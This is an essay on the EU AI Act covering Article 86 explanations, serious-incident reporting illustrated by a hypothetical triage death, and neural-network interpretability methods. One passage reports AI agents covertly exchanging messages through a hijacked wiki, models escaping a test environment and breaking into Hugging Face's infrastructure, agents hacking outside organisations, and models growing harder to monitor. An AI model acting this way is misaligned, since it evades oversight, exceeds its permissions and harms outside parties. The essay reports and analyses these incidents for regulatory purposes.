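In November 2024 the Sofia District Court referred to the CJEU a dispute between the telecoms company Yettel and a customer who had not paid his bills. The customer argued that Article 86 covered the company's automatic calculation of fees, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions, including whether a court may demand "the black box data, the source code and the algorithm". That question is important, but the case is unpromising because phone billing is not one of the uses in Annex III, and a program that adds up charges by fixed rules may not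 be an AI system.

In July 2025 the same court sent a further request in the same dispute. The Court of Justice rejected it in December 2025 as manifestly inadmissible because the Sofia court had not sufficiently explained why it needed an answer (notice of *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026).

Another reference from Sofia is closer to incident investigation. In a dispute between two insurers, the court's expert used software that, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026), simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, gives all ten questions. One is whether Article 86 requires the expert to give a full account of the algorithm "for all the calculations and assumptions made". EU Law Radar comments that requiring this would make proprietary software almost unusable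 in court, while not requiring it would mean the software licence determines how much anyone can explain. The Court may not reach this question, because Annex III uses the term "judicial authority" and a court-appointed expert is not obviously one.

### Can anyone use Article 86 yet?

Smith wrote in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (May 2026) that neither the Yettel case nor the insurance case could succeed under Article 86, "at least not yet". Article 86 had not begun to apply at the time, and it is hard to say whether it applies now.

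Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, except for the parts the article lists separately. For Annex III systems, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules on classification, logging, documentation and human oversight, do not apply until December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which is not among the listed exceptions, so it applies from 2 August 2026.

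The argument for using Article 86 now is that the timetable should be read literally. The legislature rewrote the list of exceptions in July 2026, down to single points of Article 5, and could easily have added Article 86 but did not. Anyone can look up whether Annex III mentions credit scoring or recruitment. The reasons for the delay, mainly missing standards and unprepared authorities, also matter less here, because an employer needs no harmonised standard to explain that a program ranked the applicants and a recruiter read the top twenty.

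The argument for waiting to apply Article 86 is that it covers only a "high-risk AI system", and Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is among the postponed sections. Being on the Annex III list isn't enough to make a system high-risk, because Article 6 exempts some listed systems. If Article 86 applied first, deployers would also have to explain outputs before providers had any duty under Article 13 to help them interpret those outputs.

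Article 111(2) is a further obstacle because it exempts operators of systems already on the market unless the design later changes significantly. Deployers count as operators, and every Annex III system in use in December 2026 predates the rules. On that wording, few deployers, if any, owe anyone an Article 86 explanation today.

The case for waiting therefore looks stronger, though a court could decide that Article 111(2) was meant only for the postponed duties. The Austrian manual's date of August 2026 doesn't help decide this, because the manual dates from 2025, when the high-risk rules were due to start on the same day. If Article 111(2) does cover Article 86, the effect will outlast the delay. People refused by an old, unchanged program in 2030 would still have to rely on the GDPR, which already applies.

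### A refused job applicant

Suppose the Act's high-risk rules fully apply, and an employer receives 300 applications for a job. A program ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 20. An applicant who ranked 84th receives a rejection and asks why.

Punzi and colleagues describe how such programs typically work. The software extracts the contents of the CV and the job description and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. It may then score the match by the cosine of the angle between the two,

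$$\text{score} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $u$ is the list for the CV and $v$ the list for the job. Alternatively, a language model reads both texts and produces a score or recommendation. The software ranks the candidates, and people make the final choice from the shortlist.

The applicant can probably use the GDPR, because no one read her application before the rejection. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of an automated decision. If the recruiter had read all 300 files and treated the score as one factor among several, she probably could not use the GDPR and would need Article 86 of the AI Act.

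The employer might reply, "The program compared your CV with the job description and ranked you 84th of 300. A recruiter read the first 20 applications. Your score was low mainly because you have no experience managing projects."

The employer can take the first two sentences from its records. The third is a claim about what happened inside the network, and nothing in the formula supports it. The lists $u$ and $v$ may have hundreds of entries, and none has a label such as "project management".

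The wording of Article 86 suggests that the law requires neither that third sentence nor an account of the network's inner workings to back it up. It requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision, with no reference to how the system computed its output. It also puts the duty on the employer, who usually can't see inside a bought-in model. The Court of Justice has ruled that handing over an algorithm is not an explanation, and even the generous Austrian manual doesn't require the code. An applicant wants to know whether to get more experience or to complain, and a list of the network's activations wouldn't help them decide.

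The argument for requiring more rests on the word "actually" in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. If the Court's test carries over to Article 86, the employer has to give the principles the program actually applied to this CV. A recruiter who looks at the file afterwards might notice that the applicant lacks project experience. That is a good reason to reject her, but it may not be why the program ranked her as it did. The program might have marked her down for a two-year gap during which she cared for a child. She could challenge that as discrimination, but she wouldn't learn about it from the recruiter's plausible explanation.

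None of the three articles entitles her to the weights or to an account of what each layer did. But if "main elements" includes the factors that counted against her, the employer has to identify those factors correctly, which requires someone to have tested or examined the network. The Act assumes this is possible and doesn't state what should happen when it isn't.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) recommends that each computed explanation come with a card stating its limitations in plain language, and suggests that the cards could help with both Article 13 and Article 86. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* finds computed explanations inadequate for credit scoring and argues for a broader reading of "explanation", under the name "justifiable AI".

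Justifying a rejection is easier than explaining it, because the employer doesn't need to know what the network did. It can point out that the job required project experience and the applicant had none. That would help her if she wanted to know whether the outcome was defensible, but it would not tell her whether the two-year gap was the reason she didn't get an interview.

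## Serious incidents: reporting, investigating and preserving evidence

A rejected job applicant has to ask for an explanation. When a high-risk system causes grave harm, the provider must come forward by itself, report the incident to the authorities and investigate it. Article 3(49) counts an incident or malfunction as serious if it leads, "directly or indirectly", to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
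- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- a breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A near miss does not count as a serious incident. If a hospital's program ranks a dying patient as a minor case and a nurse notices in time, there is no serious incident to report, even though the mistake would otherwise have killed the patient. The hospital must still warn the provider and the authority if it has reason to think that normal use of the program presents a risk.

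The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025. The Commission presented a draft on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025), but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. The draft (European Commission, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, 2025) has bracketed gaps for further examples, so its interpretations may well change.

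The draft sets a fairly low threshold for health, where an injury or illness that puts someone in hospital is enough, and a high one for fundamental rights. The Act's wording covers any breach of those rights, but the draft counts only breaches that significantly interfere with them on a large scale. A scoring program that rejects people from certain neighbourhoods qualifies, but a single refusal over a mistyped debt would not. Confusingly, the draft also gives a loan denied to one wrongly flagged person as an example of indirect harm.

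### When the clock starts

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". There is also an outer limit, which runs from the day of becoming aware of the incident:

- 15 days in most cases;
- 10 days if someone has died, and here the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link;
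- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states.

If the provider doesn't have all the facts in time, it may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

Under the article, the reporting period starts when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, but it is unclear when the deployer's awareness counts. If "where applicable" covers only cases in which the deployer must file the report itself, the provider's time starts when the provider learns of the incident. If it covers every case in which the deployer finds out first, the provider could lose several days before anyone contacts it. Under the draft guidance, the period mostly starts when the provider becomes aware.

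The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. Under the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider can't be reached, which under the draft includes not answering within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

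The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The Omnibus, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, makes an exception for most high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Reports on those systems go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

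If another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider of an Annex III system, Article 73 requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The draft applies this limit to financial firms, which already report major computer failures under the Digital Operational Resilience Act.

### How much must anyone know about the cause?

A wrong output can lead to a death without anyone knowing why the network produced it. The report required by Article 73 depends only on the link between the system and the harm.

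The draft's test is whether the harm would have occurred in its concrete form without the incident or malfunction, and a probable answer is enough. Suppose that out of 100 patients with a certain emergency, 70 survive if doctors see them at once and 30 survive if they wait an hour and a half. Of the 70 who die after waiting, 40 would have lived with prompt treatment, assuming that it kills nobody who would have survived the wait. The chance that the delay made the difference for any one of them is 40/70, or about 57%. If only 60 survived with prompt treatment, the chance would be 30/70, or about 43%, and the provider could argue that the patient would probably have died anyway. The provider would still have to report the incident, because Article 73 requires only suspicion when someone has died.

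The link between the system and the harm may also include a human decision. In one of the draft's examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The draft excludes harm that results from "unexpected errors by the system-users", so a provider might try to blame the doctor. But relying too much on a system is hard to call unexpected, since Article 14 requires providers to design against it.

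After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, and the investigation must include a risk assessment and corrective action. The article doesn't expressly require the provider to find out why the network gave the output. A provider that can't explain a wrong result, but retrains the network until the error disappears in tests, may therefore have met the requirement.

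The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. These can include a recall or a ban on sales, as Latham & Watkins note. Article 73 sets no standard for how certain the authority must be about the cause. A later finding that the provider broke the Act would concern duties such as testing or record-keeping, and the authority could reach it without explaining the system's output. Only a claim for compensation, which falls under civil liability law, is likely to depend on what caused the harm.

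### A wrong priority in an emergency department

Annex III includes systems that triage emergency patients. Suppose a hospital buys a newly released triage system in early 2028, when the high-risk rules apply. (As with Article 86, it is unclear whether Article 73 could apply before then.) A nurse enters a patient's symptoms, pulse and blood pressure, and a neural network assigns a priority from 1 to 5, where 1 means the patient needs a doctor at once.

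A man of 58 arrives at night with back pain and low blood pressure. Version 5.2 of the program gives him a 4. He waits 95 minutes and dies of a ruptured aorta. Forty hospitals use the same version. For now, this example assumes that the program isn't also a medical device.

| Day | Events | Duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The man dies, and nobody connects his death with the program | None yet |
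| 3 | A doctor reviewing the death sees the 4 and suspects the program | The hospital informs the provider, then the authority, and stops using the program if it may present a risk |
| 4 | The provider hears of the death and suspects a link | The provider reports immediately, even if the report is incomplete |
| 4, evening | Engineers find that version 5.2 underrates back pain in some test cases, and they have a fix | The provider informs the authority before altering the system |
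| 11 | | Last day for the authority to take measures, if the report arrived on day 4 |
| 13 or 14 | | Outer limit for the report, counted from the hospital's awareness or the provider's |

The engineers want to install the fix that evening, because another patient with back pain could arrive at any of the forty hospitals overnight. But they haven't seen the hospital's log yet, and their explanation may be wrong. If the blood pressure reading never reached the network, for example, the fix won't correct the real fault. And if the update overwrites version 5.2, an investigator who enters the man's data a month later will get the new version's output.

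### Repair or preservation

Article 73(6) addresses this conflict. The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that "involves altering the AI system" in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Read literally, this restricts only investigations, so the company could argue that an emergency fix is a repair, not an investigation. That argument looks weak, because the same paragraph makes corrective action part of the investigation. The European Commission's draft also makes the argument hard to sustain. Its factors for deciding whether an alteration has occurred include software updates and configuration changes to the components involved, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files.

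The rule does allow a quick repair, since the provider must inform the authorities but needn't wait for their permission. The engineers can write to the authority that evening, describe the change and install it a minute later. This resolves the urgent part of the conflict, because the provider can act quickly to protect the next patient.

Article 73 does not expressly require the company to keep a copy of version 5.2 once it has informed the authority, and the authority may not react for a week. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. The Omnibus lists this as an addition to the powers of a market surveillance authority, which suggests that national authorities have no equivalent express power.

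The rule also binds the provider, not the hospital, unless the hospital has had to take over the provider's duties. The hospital must keep the logs it controls, but Article 26 doesn't forbid its technicians from reinstalling the server or changing the program's settings on the night of the death. A provider might also claim that the rule doesn't cover changes made before the report, because Article 73(6) describes what the provider does "following the reporting" of an incident. A court would probably reject that claim, because accepting it would reward companies for reporting late.

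Switching the program off would preserve the evidence and protect patients from the program's mistakes. But nurses would then have to sort patients without it, and if they have relied on it for months, they may be slower or make other mistakes.

In most cases the company can avoid the dilemma by making a copy. Article 89 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation has an almost identical rule, about altering "the device or a sample of the batch concerned", which makes good sense for an insulin pump that an engineer can take apart only once. With software, the company can save the weights, the settings, the code that prepares the inputs and the logs before the update, and then experiment on a second copy without altering the system in the hospitals. This doesn't work if the network belongs to another company that offers it only as an online service. The triage company then has no weights to copy,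 and its supplier may replace the model at any time.

A real triage program may well be a medical device. Under Article 73(10), providers of AI medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights through the AI Act. In that case, the provider would report the man's death to the authorities under medical device law, which has the same ten-day limit for deaths. AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisory agency, advises providers in its non-binding guide to check for such exceptions first.

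### What the authorities can inspect

Article 74 of the AI Act gives market surveillance authorities full access to the provider's documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets, as far as their tasks require it. The conditions for source code are stricter. The authority must make a reasoned request, the code must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation must have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

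An official who only wants to know why the man got a 4 would therefore have to connect her request to a requirement such as accuracy. Even then, the source code might not help her much. A neural network's source code specifies how to do the arithmetic, but the weights are usually in a separate file, which Article 74 doesn't mention. She could argue that the weights count as code or documentation, but the Act doesn't settle whether they do. She could also ask to test the program, if version 5.2 still exists.

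If the triage program runs on another company's general-purpose model, the authority may be unable to finish its investigation because it lacks information about that model. It can then ask the AI Office to enforce access. Under Article 75(3), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the AI Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days.

### General-purpose models

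Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, already have a separate reporting duty. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Article 55 contains no equivalent of the rule against altering the system.

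The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the template's fields follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show compliance. Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but the code allows five days for reporting cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* (2026).

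The wiki case shows how an incident can fail to fit clearly into any of these categories. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and passed messages to one another in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission, which wouldn't say when it received the report. TNW could find no deadline that clearly applied, because nobody had shown measurable harm.

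In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. According to TNW, the duties in Article 55 begin only when a provider places a model on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

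By October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, over agents that had hacked outside organisations (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and how they had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about claims that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor, Uuk reports.

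## Why a network can be opaque when all its numbers are known

Suppose the official investigating the death in the emergency department gets everything she asks for: version 5.2 of the triage program, its source code, its weights and the man's data. She can inspect every number that led to the 4 and still be unable to explain why the program gave him such a low priority.

People use the phrase "black box" for three different obstacles, which the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016). The first is secrecy. SCHUFA knew how it weighted people's data but chose not to tell them, and a court can order that kind of information to be disclosed. The second is lack of expertise. Most loan applicants and judges can't read program code, but an expert witness can read it for them. The third is a mismatch between the way a network computes and the way people reason. Burrell's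 example is a network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might describe an 8 as two loops, but the network doesn't divide its task into recognising loops, bars and diagonals, so an expert won't find those steps in its weights.

Only the mismatch is the black-box problem proper, because neither a court order nor an expert can remove it. When a company says that nobody can explain its model, it helps to ask which obstacle it means. A table of six credit factors can be a trade secret even though it is easy to use, while anyone can download the weights of some large language models that no one can fully explain.

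### A network that people can read

The mismatch is absent from a small enough network. Take one that sees only an applicant's yearly income $a$ and debt $d$, both in units of €10,000. It has two hidden units and a score:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ a-d), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ d-1), \qquad \text{score} = 2h_1 - h_2.$$

The bank grants the loan if the score is at least 1. An applicant who earns €20,000 and owes €25,000 has $a = 2$ and $d = 2.5$. Then $h_1 = \max(0, -0.5) = 0$ and $h_2 = 1.5$, so the score is −1.5 and the bank refuses.

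Here the arithmetic can be read as a reason. The unit $h_1$ measures how far income exceeds debt, and $h_2$ measures how much of the debt lies above €10,000. The bank could put the calculation into words in a letter: "You owe more than you earn in a year, so nothing counted in your favour, and €15,000 of your debt counted against you."

A little algebra reduces the whole network to a lending rule. For debts up to €10,000, $h_2$ is zero and the bank lends if income exceeds debt by at least €5,000. For larger debts the condition is $2(a-d)-(d-1) \ge 1$, which simplifies to $a \ge 1.5d$, so income must be at least one and a half times the debt. Our applicant would have needed an income of €37,500 or a debt of no more than about €13,300. A pay rise to €25,000 wouldn't have changed the score, because $h_1$ stays at zero until income exceeds debt. A regulator could object to this rule, perhaps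 because it ignores savings, without running the network.

### The same scores, harder to read

Now add three more units:

$$h_3 = \max(0,\ 0.7a+0.3d), \qquad h_4 = \max(0,\ a), \qquad h_5 = \max(0,\ d),$$

$$\text{score} = 2h_1 - h_2 + 5h_3 - 3.5h_4 - 1.5h_5.$$

Income and debt are never negative, so the three new terms always cancel out and every applicant gets the same score as before. For our applicant, the terms are 10.75, −7 and −3.75. But an investigator who looked for the biggest numbers would conclude that the refusal depended mostly on $h_3$, an unnamed blend of income and debt whose contribution the other two new units cancel.

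With five units, she could find the cancellation by doing the algebra. But training only adjusts weights to reduce the loss, and the two networks have the same loss on any set of past loans, so the basic procedure does not select for the readable one.

Real networks are also too big for this kind of algebra. Reading a billion weights at one per second, nonstop, would take almost 32 years. In the car's network, the individual inputs don't explain the action either, since the brightness of a single pixel is not a reason to brake. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* says that "We understand the math of the trained network exactly", but that we don't understand why that math leads to the behaviour we see.

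### Concepts spread over many units

A large network would be easier to understand if each unit stood for one thing, as $h_1$ and $h_2$ do. It may instead use a distributed representation, in which a concept corresponds to a pattern across many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea that concepts need not line up with single neurons to Smolensky's 1986 work.

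Superposition is the more specific idea that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with five concepts in two neurons. The two activations serve as coordinates on a sheet of paper, and each concept has its own direction, 72 degrees from the next. "Dog" points at 0 degrees, "apple" at 72 and "heart" at 144. To measure how strongly a concept is present, the network multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of that concept's direction and adds the results. If the activations and the concept's direction are both drawn as arrows of length 1, the sum is the cosine of the angle between them.

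If only "dog" is present, the reading for "dog" is 1, for "apple" 0.31 and for "heart" −0.81, so "dog" is clearly the highest. If "dog" and "heart" are both present, each reading is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the reading for "apple" is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, so the network would wrongly detect an apple. The scheme works only if dogs and hearts rarely appear together. With more neurons, a great many directions can be almost at right angles to each other, which makes the interference much smaller. Astral Codex Ten describes a small network trained at Anthropic that had to keep track of 400 features with 30 neurons.

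If large networks work this way, an investigator learns little from seeing that a particular neuron was active. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the individual neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". Much of the field then turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to separate the mixed activations into single concepts.

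### Are single neurons understandable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who found the early evidence for superposition, said they had misread it. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own neurons are mostly legible. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape common to both.

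That neuron belonged to InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network in which researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Cammarata blames faults in its architecture. After later architectural improvements, with size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Smaller versions used coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated things together as the theory of superposition would predict.

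In language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its poles. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, though it used weaker tools and studied a different model.

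The results depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one job with an offshoot, but a stricter judge could count two. Cammarata also concedes that the percentages change with the thresholds.

Predicting when a neuron fires is a harder test than judging what job it does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and other colleagues of Cammarata at the company Goodfire (2026) had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does in another Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched a neuron off and replaced it with activations guessed from its description, which repaired 73%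 of the repairable damage. These results apply to strong activations, and the researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar result at Anthropic by examining what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel author John. This seemingly arbitrary mixture is explained by the neuron's effect on the output, since in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

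Other researchers are less convinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' inner workings. Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects little superposition in the neurons, because the interference would be too great, but does expect something like it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) remarks that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on the leading companies' unpublished architectures.

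The objection that matters most to an investigator is the number of neurons left to examine. Tigges and colleagues found that silencing the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. This is the pseudonymous authors' first post, and they haven't yet tested the 90% claim.

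Both sides could be right. If 3% of those 286,000 neurons could not be explained, a share taken from Cammarata's estimate for a different model, about 8,600 neurons would be left unexplained for a single token. Even if every neuron had a clear label, somebody would still have to work out how 286,000 contributions combined into one word, and an answer may run to a thousand words. The loan network was readable because it had only two units and both had meanings. The new work suggests that the units in large networks may have meanings too, but there are many more of them.

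Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of the mechanisms of the company's models. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team has moved towards research with nearer-term safety uses, partly because recent incidents have created a growing need for forensic investigation.

### From opacity to unlawfulness

Some people conclude that deep networks, meaning those with many layers, have no place in decisions about loans, jobs or medical care. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

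1. A decision that seriously affects someone is lawful only if the decision-maker can give the reasons for it.
2. Nobody can give the reasons for a network's output without understanding how the network produced it.
3. Nobody understands how a deep network produces a particular output.
4. Therefore deep networks cannot lawfully make decisions that seriously affect people.

EU law only partly supports the demand for reasons, since Article 86 of the AI Act covers only some high-risk systems. The Act also regulates credit scoring and recruitment as high-risk uses, which suggests that it is not unlawful to use any neural network for them. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions, but it applies equally to a two-line lending rule and a deep network.

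Some reasons can be found without understanding the network's insides. The bank can find a counterfactual explanation by rerunning the network with other debt figures. This works well with two inputs, but a 600-word CV has no short list of things to change, and the employer may never think to test the CV without its two-year gap.

Researchers understand some small deep networks, at least in part, and still disagree about how well they understand large ones, so the claim that nobody understands deep networks is too broad. But if a deployer can't find out what counted against a person, it can't be sure of giving the explanation that Article 86 requires, and it takes a legal risk by using the system anyway.

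### The case for readable models

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that an explanation added to a black box model afterwards can't be completely faithful to it. If the explanation matched the model in every case, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well.

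Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a program whose workings are secret and which American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin's group found a one-sentence rule that is about as accurate. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rule may well be unfair, since it treats young men differently from young women, but anyone who reads it can see that and object.

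The usual argument against readable models is that they are less accurate, and that their extra errors harm other people. If a readable triage program misjudged one more patient in a thousand than an opaque one, a hospital with 50,000 emergency patients a year would misjudge 50 more patients annually. In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), Rudin and Joanna Radin recall an audience asked to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of killing the patient and an unexplainable robot with a 2% risk. All but one person chose the robot. Rudin and Radin object that the choice left out a robot that was both safe and understandable.

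Their objection is strong for data in tables, such as incomes, debts and blood pressures. In a 2018 competition on explaining credit decisions, Rudin's team submitted a readable model that was about as accurate as the black boxes the team had tried. Readable models can also be more accurate in practice than in tests, because a loan officer who can follow the calculation is more likely to notice a mistyped debt.

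The case is weaker for images, sound and free text. No short rule about pixels will find a cyclist in low sun. Rudin and colleagues have built image networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, and a user can see which parts were matched. But deep layers still compute the similarity, so a user who finds a match strange can't tell why the network rated it as close. A compromise for job applications is to have a language model extract the years of experience and qualifications from each CV, and a readable rule do the ranking. The extraction would remain opaque, but the applicant could check its results against her own CV. The car can't have a similar check, because nobody can review a list of detected objects in the half-second before it has to brake.

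### Human decisions are opaque too

Neuroscientists can't read a loan officer's reasons from her brain, and her own account may be wrong. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it could have mattered. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people who demand a full account of a machine's inner workings hold it to a standard that no human decision-maker meets.

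This is a good answer to anyone who wants every activation explained before a network may assess a loan, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless. When the law requires a judge or an official to give reasons, those reasons must be grounds that others can examine and appeal against, and someone has to answer for them. A network can also make the same mistake in many places at once. Version 5.2 underrated back pain in forty hospitals at the same time, whereas a tired nurse may underrate it on one night.

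One advantage of a network over a human recruiter is that an employer can run it a thousand times on the same CV with and without a two-year gap. A recruiter who has read one version can't forget it before reading the other.

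## Explanations computed from a network, and how far they can be trusted

Several methods for explaining an output also rerun the network on changed inputs. Others use calculus or examine the network's internal units. All of them reduce the network's arithmetic to something short, such as a ranking of the inputs, which a bank could put in a letter. An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the output.

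The methods give different explanations even for the two-input loan network of the previous section, where we can follow every step. That network gave an applicant with an income of €20,000 and debts of €25,000 a score of −1.5, below the bank's minimum of 1 for a loan.

### Gradients and saliency maps

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount. For the refused applicant,

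$$\frac{\partial\,\text{score}}{\partial a} = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{score}}{\partial d} = -1.$$

Debt lowers the score by one point per €10,000. Income has no effect, because $h_1$, the unit that compares income with debt, stays at zero.

For an image, software computes the gradient for every pixel and displays the results as a picture called a saliency map. If the car's network missed the cyclist and the map is brightest around the low sun, an engineer might suspect glare.

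### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates a complicated model with a simple one near a single input. It has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, for instance a CV with some words removed.
2. Run the network on each copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs. Its weights are the explanation.

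If the four invented applicants' incomes and debts are each €2,000 above or below the real applicant's, all four owe more than they earn, so LIME gives the same weights as the gradient, 0 for income and −1 for debt. If the differences are €10,000 instead, the invented applicant who earns €30,000 and owes €15,000 scores 2.5, while the others score −0.5, −2.5 and −2.5. The best-fitting weights are then +0.75 for income and −1.75 for debt.

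Nothing in the network determines which distance is right. LIME also draws its copies at random, so two runs can give different explanations of the same refusal. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such uncertainty.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a model's output among its inputs, under the name SHAP. The share of input $i$ is

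$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, and $f(S)$ is the output when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values, such as those of a typical customer. The formula is equivalent to switching the inputs from baseline to applicant one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change each switch makes.

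Suppose the baseline is someone who earns €10,000 and owes nothing, with a score of 2. If we switch income first, the score rises to 4, and switching debt then lowers it to −1.5. If we switch debt first, the score falls to −1.5, and switching income then changes nothing. Income's share is the average of +2 and 0, which is +1. Debt's share is the average of −5.5 and −3.5, which is −4.5. The two shares add up to −3.5, the gap between the baseline's score and the applicant's.

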